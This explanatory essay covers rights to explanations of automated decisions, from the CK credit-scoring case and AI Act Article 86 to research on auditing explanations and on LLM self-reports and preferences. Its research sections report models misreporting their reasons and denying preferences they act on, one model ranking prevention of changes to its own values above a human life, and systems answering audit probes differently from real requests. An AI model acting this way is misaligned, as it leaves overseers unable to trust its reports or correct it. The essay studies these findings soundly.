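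Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The company argued that everything else was a protected trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at her score. The company told her nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to do so. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert.

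The expert said that CK needed at least the data about her that the company used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The company should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information sent to CK showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

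### What the company must tell her

The Court of Justice held that CK is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and to understand the reasons well enough to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain its system even if the system is complicated. If the operator received a different result from the one CK was shown, the company must explain the difference.

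The Court added that the Vienna court *could* find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This amounts to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not require it. The Court also did not specify which change a company should report when several would work. For example, either lower debt or a guarantor would get the one high earner whom the example lender refuses accepted.

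Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected this blanket rule. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which could include the expert's list of scores.

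The Vienna court had also asked whether an explanation counts as meaningful only if the recipient can check that it is accurate. The Court required a true account of what the company did, but did not expressly entitle CK to the evidence she would need to check that account. The right of verification that the Court mentioned concerns her own personal data.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the current text on its page *Article 86*. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

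Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already grants the right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. CK would therefore rely on the GDPR. Article 86 could help someone refused by a bank employee who treated a score as one consideration among several, because that decision is not fully automated.

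It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the text on EUR-Lex, an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it already applies.

However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. These rules start on 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, confirms that creditworthiness systems are high-risk. A company could argue that before December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain.

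The amended Article 111(2) strengthens that argument. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems introduced before the postponed rules take effect only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Read literally, this means Article 86 does not apply to a company using an existing credit-scoring system until the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

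Both rights to an explanation are mainly local, because they concern one decision about one person. They are also partly global, since the principles behind CK's score presumably applied to other people, and a description of an AI system's role in a procedure may hold for everyone who goes through it. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR are more clearly global. They require a company to tell people about the logic of its automated decisions when it obtains their data, usually before it has made any decision about them.

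### Comparing letters with other applicants

CK had reason to be suspicious because the information she received contradicted her own refusal. A false explanation that fits the refusal is harder to detect. Suppose the example lender tells a refused applicant, "We refuse everyone with high debt." This fits her own case, but the lender approves applicants with high debt if they also have a high income and a guarantor. She could discover the falsehood by comparing letters with one of them.

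In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many cases such comparisons require. In their framework, a group of users or a regulator pools the decisions and explanations that people have received. Each explanation has a region around one person and a simple rule meant to match the model in that region. For the letter above, the region is everyone with high debt and the rule is "refuse".

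An explanation's *local loss* is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely, the letter's local loss is 1/4, because the lender approves one of the four kinds with high debt. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, such as 0.1, and calls an explanation bad if its local loss reaches γ. The auditor wants to estimate what share of all explanations are bad.

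To do this, the auditor splits a random sample of people in two and uses the second half to test the explanations given to the first. A person can test an explanation only if they fall within its region, so the number of people needed depends on the *locality* λ, the smallest share of the population in any explanation's region.

Let ε₁ be the permitted relative error in the threshold and ε₂ the permitted error in the estimated share. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this many people are enough:

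1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²).

If every region contains at least a quarter of the population, and γ, ε₁ and ε₂ are all 0.1, this comes to 100 + 40,000 = 40,100 people. A large consumer organisation might be able to collect that many cases.

### Why many features defeat the check

They also prove a lower bound. For any method of auditing, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of people *n* satisfies

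*n* ≤ 1/(2592 × λ^(1 − 8ε)),

where ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂ and must be below 1/48. The bound holds even for very simple explanations, such as anchors, whose region is a range of values for each feature and whose rule always gives the same label.

Suppose that each explanation specifies a range for every one of *d* independent features, and that each range includes half the population. The region then contains a share λ = 1/2^*d* of all people. With ε = 0.01, the exponent is 0.92, and the bound gives the following numbers:

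| Features | Share of people in each region | Audit can still fail with |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 in a million | 133 people |
| 50 | About 1 in 10^15 | 27 billion people |
| 100 | About 1 in 10^30 | 2 × 10^24 people |

With 50 features, even a sample three times the size of the world's population may not be enough. With 20 features, the lower bound is 133 people and the upper bound, with the same tolerances and γ = 0.1, is about a trillion, so the required sample size could be anywhere between them.

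A provider could make its explanations easier to check by giving them wider regions, but they might then be wrong more often. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. If an explanation uses a linear rule within a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most a share 3^(1−*d*) of all the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one point in a billion. This theorem concerns a different kind of explanation from the lower bound, so the two numbers cannot simply be combined, but it shows that an accurate explanation may have to be extremely local. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the same for photographs, where a linear surrogate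 fitted to one picture of a husky would work for hardly any other natural picture.

The formula that the Vienna court's expert asked for is much easier to check, because it is a global explanation and an auditor can test it on anyone who has been scored. If the auditor has the data and scores of 59 people chosen at random, and the formula reproduces all 59 scores, the auditor can be 95% confident that it is wrong for fewer than 5% of the population. The Court did not accept a formula as an explanation on its own because CK may find it hard to understand. But an expert could use it to check the simpler account she receives.

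### Explanations that pass and still mislead

Even a complete set of decisions may not expose a misleading explanation. Suppose a lender refuses people because of their nationality, and everyone of that nationality lives in one district, where nobody else lives. The explanation "we refuse people from this district" matches every decision, so people can't discover the real reason by comparing their letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat a low local loss as necessary for trust but not sufficient.

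Their framework also leaves out Shapley values, which don't specify a region or a rule for predicting other people's decisions. If a lender says that an applicant's age lowered their score by 0.2, no other applicant's decision would directly contradict this. An outsider who knows the average score can check that the shares add up correctly, but many false sets of shares have the same total.

### One query for a linear model

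In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) reached a much more encouraging result for a different task. Their auditor tests whether a model is sensitive to one feature, meaning that changing this feature alone can change the decision. The auditor chooses the queries, and the provider answers each with a label and an explanation. If the explanation is the nearest counterfactual, one query is enough for a linear classifier.

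A linear classifier adds up weighted features and approves anyone whose total reaches a cut-off. Suppose the total is

3 × income − 4 × debt + 0 × age,

with income and debt in units of €10,000 and age in decades. An applicant falls 5 points short. The nearest approved applicant, measured by ordinary straight-line distance, always lies in the direction of the weights. Here that means €6,000 more income and €8,000 less debt, which add 1.8 and 3.2 points, and the same age. The auditor sees that age has not changed and concludes that its weight is zero. If the model gave age any weight at all, the nearest counterfactual would change age too.

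Without explanations, the auditor could submit random pairs of applicants who differ only in age. The auditor would need about 300 pairs, or 600 queries, to have a 95% chance of finding an effect that appears in 1% of pairs.

The shortcut depends on how the provider measures distance. Wachter and colleagues preferred a distance that tends to change few features. With equal scales for all three features, that distance would give a counterfactual here with €12,500 less debt and the same income, even though income matters. The shortcut also requires features that can change by small amounts. The example lender is a linear classifier, since it approves when 2 × (high income) + (low debt) + (guarantor) is at least 3. But "add a guarantor" is a nearest counterfactual for the high earner it refuses, and it leaves income and debt unchanged although both matter.

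The savings are smaller for other explanations and models. For linear classifiers with anchors, Yadav and colleagues prove a worst-case bound no better than the one for learning the model without explanations. For decision trees whose explanations show the path an input takes, the number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of nodes. In their experiments, anchors and paths both helped considerably more than in the worst case.

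### Why the two results are compatible

*XAudit* uses explanations as evidence about a model, while Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg test whether the explanations are accurate. A single query is enough for Yadav and colleagues because they assume the provider tells the truth and the auditor knows the model is linear. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg assume neither, and their auditor also has to work with people drawn at random.

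The result depends on the provider's honesty. Suppose the model above gives age a weight of 2 instead of 0, but the provider still reports €6,000 more income, €8,000 less debt and the same age. If the auditor submits that altered application, the model approves it, but the reported change isn't the nearest one that works. An auditor who believes it is will wrongly conclude that age has no effect.

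The auditor could discover this with one more query. The altered applicant is exactly at the cut-off, so making that applicant a year younger lowers the total by 0.2 and leads to a refusal. An auditor who can choose queries can also test a very local explanation by inventing people in its region, instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. If the auditor invents 59 people and the explanation gives the right decision for all of them, it is probably right for at least 95% of people generated in the same way. However, the invented people may be unrealistic, and checking one explanation provides little evidence about the others.

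CK could not test the explanation she was given like this, because the credit agency scored real people using data it had assembled itself. A provider could also answer probes differently from ordinary requests, in which case those answers would not show how it treats real applicants.

### Giving somebody else the evidence

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that checking explanations in complex cases requires a third-party auditor with more access to the model. That access could include the model's full specification and parameters, or even the training data. They leave open how much access would be enough. The auditor would not have to disclose a company's secrets to the people who receive the explanations.

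The law already provides some of this access. Article 58 of the GDPR allows data protection authorities to demand all the information they need for their work. The Court's ruling on trade secrets also gives them or a court a role in disputes like CK's. Under the AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request information and documentation through the authority that supervises the market. Under the Digital Omnibus, this authority should respond without undue delay.

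A provider can also agree on a method of explanation with the auditor before the first query, as in the procedure that Yadav and colleagues describe. This prevents the provider from choosing whichever method gives the most flattering explanation in each case, although it could still apply the agreed method dishonestly.

BEUC wants guidelines under which organisations would explain significant decisions without being asked, and would give reasons within a short deadline if they refused to explain. People could then complain to a supervisory authority if the explanation suggested a breach of the AI Act. In CK's case, an authority could start by putting her data into the company's formula and checking whether it produces the assessment that led to the refusal.

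## A language model choosing between two drugs

CK could question only the company that ran the scoring system, but an outsider can ask a language model to give a reason for its answer and compare that reason with the model's behaviour. Freedman and Toni (2026) made this comparison in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* for several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They asked each model which of two options, such as two drugs, was better and which attribute mattered most. Then they worked out from many choices which attribute had probably mattered.

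### Four hundred trade-offs

For the drugs, the stated aim was the best outcome for patients over five years. Each drug had low, medium or high efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to answer in one line, such as "B. Safety". Two other themes, public policies and software, had the same structure but different attributes.

Freedman and Toni kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute, so that every problem involved a trade-off. They used 400 problems per theme to fit their explanation and another 100 to test it. They wrote each problem in four versions, using two orders of the attributes and two orders of the options. If the options appeared in only one order, a model that favours whichever option comes first would seem to favour that option's attributes.

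Freedman and Toni took three answers to each version, for a total of 4,800 answers for fitting and 1,200 for testing. At the 2016 price, the 4,800 would cost $2.40, although language model providers charge by the amount of text. The other models were GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. They ran all four models in two settings, one with more reasoning before the answer and one with little or none.

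### From weights to a single choice

They fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices in each theme and setting. It codes low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. For each attribute *j*, *d*ⱼ is option A's level minus option B's, so it runs from −2 to 2. If *p* is the probability that the model chooses A, then

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ*d*ⱼ.

β₀ captures any general tendency to answer "A". The weights βⱼ are a global explanation, because they describe how much each attribute counts in every choice of this kind. Multiplying a weight by the difference in one particular pair gives that attribute's contribution, βⱼ*d*ⱼ, and the contributions are a local explanation. GLocalX built a global explanation out of local ones, whereas here the local explanation comes from the global one and needs no further queries.

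Freedman and Toni give the relative weights for Qwen3-14B's choices between policies, in the setting without extended reasoning. The two policies below are invented.

| Attribute | Weight | Policy A | Policy B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.399 | High | Medium | 1 | +0.399 |
| Compliance | 0.223 | Low | High | −2 | −0.446 |
| Safety | 0.216 | High | Medium | 1 | +0.216 |
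| Ease of implementation | 0.162 | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The total is +0.169, so the regression predicts A. The inferred reason is effectiveness, because it contributes most in favor of A. Compliance has a contribution that is larger in size, but it counts against A. For a pair of equally effective options, effectiveness would contribute nothing, even though it has the largest weight.

These weights are shares that add up to 1, so they don't determine the probability of choosing A. Suppose the real weights are five times as large and β₀ is zero, so the model chooses A with a probability of 70%. That probability would fall to 24% if both policies had medium effectiveness and to 44% if both had medium safety, so either change would make B the more likely choice. A model that named safety as its reason would therefore count as wrong in this test, even though safety was also necessary for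 the predicted choice.

### How often the named attribute matched

The regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on the test problems, which is its fidelity as a surrogate. A rule that weights all attributes equally predicted 69.2%, and a rule that picks the option that is better on more attributes predicted 63.4%.

No rule could have matched 100% of the answers, because the models were inconsistent. Each test problem had twelve answers (four versions, three samples each), and two answers to the same problem matched only 73.3% of the time. A rule that always picks the same option for a given problem could therefore match at most about 86% of the answers.

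The attribute the model named matched the inferred one in 61.0% of cases, while random naming would have matched in 25%. Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a separate conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. The highest-scoring attribute matched the inferred one about as often, in 61.3% of cases.

The 61.0% probably understates how well the models did. Freedman and Toni infer the reason for the choice that the regression predicts, but in 19.6% of cases the model chose the other option. In those cases the inferred attribute favours the option the model rejected, so a sensible answer is unlikely to match it. If none of those cases matched, the rate in the remaining cases would be 61.0/80.4, or about 76%.

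Many of the other mismatches came from cases where two attributes favoured the model's choice almost equally. For this analysis, Freedman and Toni inferred the reason for the choice the model actually made, and measured the gap between the two largest contributions in favour of that choice. The named and inferred attributes differed in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps, and still differed in 11.0% of cases in the quarter with the largest.

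The rate also varied widely between models. GPT-5-mini matched more often than the smaller GPT-5-nano in every theme and setting. More reasoning raised the rate for both of them and for Qwen3-14B in all three themes, to an average of 78% for GPT-5-mini. Ministral's reasoning version matched less often than its ordinary version, but its choices were also harder to predict.

The models were not naming attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, and the regression identified it in at most 1.6%.

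### Removing one reason or the other

When the named and inferred attributes differ, either could be the better explanation. Freedman and Toni tested which was better on 314 disagreements across three combinations of model and theme. They removed one attribute from both options, queried the model again, and checked whether its choice changed. In a second test, they set the attribute to medium for both options instead of removing it.

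| Change to the prompt | Choice changed, inferred attribute | Choice changed, named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute removed | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to medium | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The inferred attribute mattered more often than the named one. Some choices would probably have changed without any intervention, since the models don't always repeat their answers, but that applies to both columns. The named attribute may also have mattered, because two attributes can both be necessary for the same choice, as in the policy example.

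Freedman and Toni describe the regression as a reconstruction of how the model decides, not a direct observation of it. The result depends slightly on the regression's form. They tried one version with separate weights for one-step and two-step differences, and another that can represent combinations of attributes. These predicted choices about equally well, but inferred a different attribute than the original regression did in about 4% and 7% of cases, respectively.

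The problems are also artificial, and Freedman and Toni leave open whether the findings apply to richer decisions. But they found the same pattern with six attributes, in a choice between plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks. The regression predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices there, and the named attribute matched in 64.4% of cases.

Weights fitted to one model may not describe another. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted similar regressions to language models that judge other models' answers. Each judge's weights were reproducible, with a reliability of at least 0.911, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was 0.609.

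### Preferences with a known answer

Freedman and Toni did not know in advance how the models weighted the attributes. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) chose the weights themselves and fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to use them. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) requires more than query access, but because the weights are known, the experiment shows how accurate a model's reports can be.

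Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom chose between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. They drew each attribute's weight at random from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights in the examples.

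To check that the training had worked, the researchers fitted logistic regressions to new choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84. Then, in separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54.

Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4o's reports correlated with the same estimates at only 0.10, so general knowledge about what people like cannot explain the result. The model also couldn't have inferred its weights from its earlier answers, because the reports and choices came from separate conversations.

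Plunkett and colleagues next trained the model on correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. The correlation rose to 0.74, which means the reports accounted for 55% of the variation in the weights (the square of the correlation), up from 29% before this training. For characters whose preferences had not been part of any fine-tuning, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The highest correlation they cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

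These results do not establish how the model produces its reports. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they point out that the fine-tuning may have stored a fact about each character's preferences. The model could then retrieve that fact without monitoring how it makes a decision. Plunkett and colleagues also leave this possibility open.

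### What a model's own explanation is worth

Accurate choices do not guarantee accurate reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and compared two copies of one Qwen3 model saved at different points in its training.

| | Earlier copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between intended weights and choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
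| Correlation between choices and reports | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Both copies made good choices, but only the later one described them well. Two smaller models also made good choices, but their reports correlated negatively with those choices. Each report consists of five numbers, and someone who read only the reports could not tell which ones were accurate.

Atkinson and colleagues found that the choices and the reports relied on more of the same parts of the network in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones. But checking this requires the model's weights, and the two groups' scores overlap too much to classify a single model reliably.

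An outsider who asks a model why it chose a drug therefore gets a hypothesis to test. If the answer is safety, the outsider can give both drugs the same safety level and repeat the choice many times, listing the drugs in both orders. With 100 answers before the change and 100 after it, the standard error of the difference is at most about seven percentage points, which is small enough to detect the fall from 70% to 44% in the policy example. This test shows whether safety mattered, but the outsider has to repeat it with the other attributes to find out whether safety mattered *most*.

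When a model repeatedly makes decisions based on a few listed attributes, an outsider can fit a regression to its choices instead of asking how it made them. Singh and colleagues note that an outsider can estimate the weights in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment this way. A model's own account would be more useful for a rare or complicated decision that nobody can repeat hundreds of times with controlled changes, but such accounts are also the hardest to check.

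### One number for every outcome

A regression needs attributes that all the options share, but in many choices the options share none. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes as different as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They gave each outcome a *utility*, a number that is higher the more a model tends to prefer that outcome.

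Their formula assumes that the utility of an outcome *x* varies from answer to answer around a mean μ(*x*), with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*))/√(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, this is Φ(1), or 84%.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so asking about each pair once in each order would take 249,500 queries. Mazeika and colleagues instead began with a random selection of pairs, fitted the utilities, and then concentrated on pairs with similar utilities and on outcomes they had rarely compared.

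They call the fitted utilities a "global explanation" of the model's preferences, and found that it became more accurate as models grew. But it explains little about any single choice. If a model prefers the kayak to a horse, the only local explanation the utilities provide is that the kayak has the higher utility. They also can't predict choices about an outcome that wasn't on the list.

Mazeika and colleagues also used utilities to calculate exchange rates. For each kind of good, they fitted a curve *a* ln(*N*) + *b* to the utility of *N* units, then found the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. They note that the model may deny such a preference when asked outright, so its stated preferences may again differ from the inferred ones.

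The logarithm makes exchange rates sensitive to small errors. If *a* is 0.5 for American lives, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life doubles each time the gap between the two values of *b* widens by 0.35, about a third of the difference in the example above.

### When the model has no preference

The prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so a model without a preference still had to choose. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as indifference and average over both orders, which gives a 50–50 preference.

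This interpretation fits the example, but other behaviour can produce the same average. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that one model's repeated choices may mix several rankings. If a model strongly preferred the car in half its answers and the money in the other half, the average would also be 50–50. Opposite effects can cancel out in the same way to produce a flat partial dependence curve.

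An outsider can also let the model decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the answers "equal preference" and "depends". When it asked them directly about their preferences, between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. A complete ranking based on forced choices may therefore contain many preferences that the model would not express if it could give a neutral answer.

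### The same choice in a news article

A model's fitted utilities stayed highly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, rephrased them, added typing errors and changed the labels "A" and "B". The utilities also changed little when the question followed a long software engineering task. These tests address a common objection to fitted utilities, that a model's preferences shift with the wording of the question.

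*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found much larger shifts when the question was part of a writing task. Five models made choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without a writing task. In one experiment, they compared countries on qualities such as how interesting their culture is. Changing the task significantly altered Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%.

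A second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, with 122,500 answers per model. The broad order hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing changes to an AI's own values ranked above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, but in none when it was a news article.

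Exchange rates were even less stable. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate as the ratio of two utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest. For the most extreme 5% of pairs, it was at least 38 times the lowest on average. Some of these extreme shifts may come from dividing by a utility close to zero, where a small change in that utility changes the ratio enormously.

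The objection therefore applies most strongly to precise exchange rates and rankings of similar outcomes. It does little to weaken a general finding, such as that a model prefers saving lives to receiving money. Trhlik and colleagues also found that asking the question without a task often produced outlying results rather than an average of the results from the other conditions. An outsider who wants to know how a model makes trade-offs in news articles should put the choices inside requests for news articles.

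Trhlik and colleagues did not determine whether the task changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. Predicting the model's choices in that task does not require knowing which.

### Preferred outcomes and better essays

Fitted utilities can also predict choices well without predicting other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models and used them to predict 94.4% of the models' choices between new pairs of outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, telling each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won.

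If the utilities worked as incentives, a model should have written better entries when the prize was an outcome it ranked highly. Other language models, which were not shown the prizes, compared the entries and picked the one written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The judges could detect differences in quality, since they preferred the entry written when the prompt urged the model to make an effort 76.8% of the time. Prizes could also affect the writing. When the prize was something generally harmful, the judges preferred the entry written for it over one with no stated prize only 40.5% of the time.

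## One language model answer traced to its prompt

Freedman and Toni inferred their models' values from hundreds of similar choices. To explain a single answer, an outsider can change parts of the prompt and see how the answer changes. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) did this with a puzzle that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, usually got wrong.

In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. In the reworded version, the trolley is heading away from the people. Pulling the lever can switch its direction and may cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model must answer "True" or "False" to the statement that you should not pull the lever. The right answer is "True", because the people are safe as long as the trolley keeps going. GPT-4o mini answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

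The parts of the input are now the 47 words of the story. An outsider can keep or hide each one, which gives about 141 trillion versions. Most of these are unrealistic inputs, because the missing words leave broken sentences.

### Turning text into a number

Attribution methods divide a number among the parts of an input, but a language model returns text, so its reply must first be turned into a number. Suppose a shorter prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative, then gives a sentence from Kang and colleagues, "Her acting never fails to impress." The model replies, "Positive: the reviewer admires her acting." An outsider can delete "never" and measure how much the probability of the original reply's tokens changes, how much less or more often the model answers "Positive" over repeated queries, or how similar the new reply is to the original.

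If the interface returns token probabilities, the outsider can read the probability that the reply begins with "Positive", which might fall from 0.9 to 0.1. This takes two queries and has almost no sampling noise. For the trolley puzzle, Kang and colleagues used the log probability of "True" minus that of "False", which is about −2.5 when the model answers "False" 92.1% of the time. On this scale, a rise in "True" from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 7.9% to about 46%. A word can therefore get a high score even though hiding it hardly ever changes the answer users see.

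For longer answers, Kang and colleagues hid parts of the prompt and measured how probable the original answer remained. This requires the model's probability for a text supplied to it, which they could compute because they ran an open model themselves. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, note that such probabilities are easy to get from a model that runs locally, as opposed to one behind a chatbot or a vendor's API.

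The outsider can measure how often an answer occurs through any interface, as long as the answers fall into a few categories. They could ask for 100 replies with "never" in the prompt and 100 without it, and count how many begin with "Positive". A fall from 90% to 10% would be unmistakable, but small effects are harder to establish. Hiding each of the trolley story's 47 words in turn, with 100 replies to each version and to the original, takes 4,800 queries, which would cost $2.40 at the 2016 price. If none of the words mattered, about two of the 47 would still appear to matter by chance in a test at the 95% level.

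Comparing open-ended answers with the original reply requires a measure of similarity, and counting shared words is a poor measure. "Negative: the reviewer dislikes her acting" and the original reply share four of their eight distinct words, a similarity of 0.5. "Positive: she always acts impressively" scores only 0.1, though it means much the same as the original. Kang and colleagues mention measures based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. These should handle paraphrases better.

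Even with a good measure, the outsider has to find out how much replies to the same prompt vary. Suppose fresh replies to the unchanged prompt have an average similarity of 0.80 to the original reply, and replies to the prompt with a part deleted average 0.75. The deletion then accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.25 drop from a perfect score of 1.

### Two words that depend on each other

The simplest attribution hides one word at a time. Here are invented probabilities of "Positive" for the four versions of the review in which "never" and "fails" can each stay or go:

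| Words kept | Probability of "Positive" |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 0.9 |
| "fails" only | 0.1 |
| "never" only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.8 |

Hiding "never" lowers the probability by 0.8 and hiding "fails" lowers it by 0.7, so each word looks like strong praise. If their effects added up, hiding both would lower the probability by 1.5, but a probability can't fall by more than 1. Hiding both actually lowers it by 0.1. Kang and colleagues use this sentence to show that methods that score every word separately make the same mistake, assigning positive sentiment to both words.

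Shapley values, which average a word's effect over every order of adding the words, do not fix this. Adding "never" raises the probability by 0.8 when "fails" is there and lowers it by 0.6 when it isn't. These effects nearly cancel in the average, so the Shapley value of "never" is only 0.1. The value of "fails" is 0, and together these values make both words look unimportant.

The Fourier expansion, which gives every combination of words its own term, keeps them apart. Let *n* be +1 if "never" is present and −1 if not, and let *f* do the same for "fails". The probability is then

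0.5 + 0.05*n* + 0.35*nf*.

The large term is for the pair of words. It raises the probability when both are present or both are missing, and lowers it when only one is present.

What takes the place of a hidden word also matters. Kang and colleagues put in a marker for an unknown word. Shilpika and colleagues instead consider every token that could have stood there, weighted by how likely the model finds it in that context. A token's score is

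ln[P(answer given the prompt) / P(answer given the prompt with that token left open)].

Suppose the model assigns "never" a probability of 50% in the review and the other 50% to words like "often", which would make the review negative. The denominator is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the score for "never" is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. This method avoids gaps in the text, but it gives predictable words low scores. If "never" were 95% likely, its score would be only 0.05, although the answer would depend on it just as much.

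### Finding a few strong combinations

SPEX is short for Spectral Explainer, a name that Koriche and Bounia later also gave to their global method. SPEX is local because it explains one output, using the words, sentences or image patches of one input as features.

The trolley story has 178,365 combinations of four words alone, so SPEX cannot measure each one. It assumes that only a few terms are large and that these involve few words. It then works as follows:

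1. It queries the model with 256 patterns of hidden words. The patterns sort all possible terms into 256 bins, and a calculation on the scores gives the total of the terms in each bin. If large terms are rare, most bins contain at most one.
2. It repeats the 256 queries after switching certain words, so that hidden ones become visible and visible ones hidden. This reverses the sign of every term that contains an odd number of the switched words.
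3. It uses the pattern of reversals to identify the words in each large term. Switching one word at a time would take 47 repetitions. An error-correcting code, designed to recover messages from noisy channels, needs about 28 and tolerates some wrong signs.
4. It subtracts the terms it has identified, which can expose others in the same bins, and tries again.

SPEX does all this with three independent sets of bins. For *n* words and the settings Kang and colleagues used in their main experiments, the number of queries is roughly

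3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ *n*.

The trolley story therefore takes about 21,000 queries, which cost $11 at the 2016 price. A 1,000-word text takes about 38,000 queries, although it has over 8 trillion combinations of five words.

For GPT-4o mini's wrong answer, SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while the last sentence, about the physical strain, seemed to push towards the right answer. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues see these words as typical of the original trolley problem and suggest that the model may be overfitted to it, which would mean it was answering that problem instead of the one in the prompt.

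It is plausible that the model recognises the famous puzzle, but the interaction doesn't establish this. In a Fourier expansion, a negative term for four words lowers the score when all four are visible, raises it when exactly one is hidden, and lowers it again when two are. Recognising the puzzle would not quite produce this pattern, so the reader has to interpret the term together with the smaller ones. Retelling the story with a runaway wagon and a switch would be a more direct test. If "True" became much more common, the familiar wording would be a likely cause of the error.

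### Tests of SPEX and a cheaper successor

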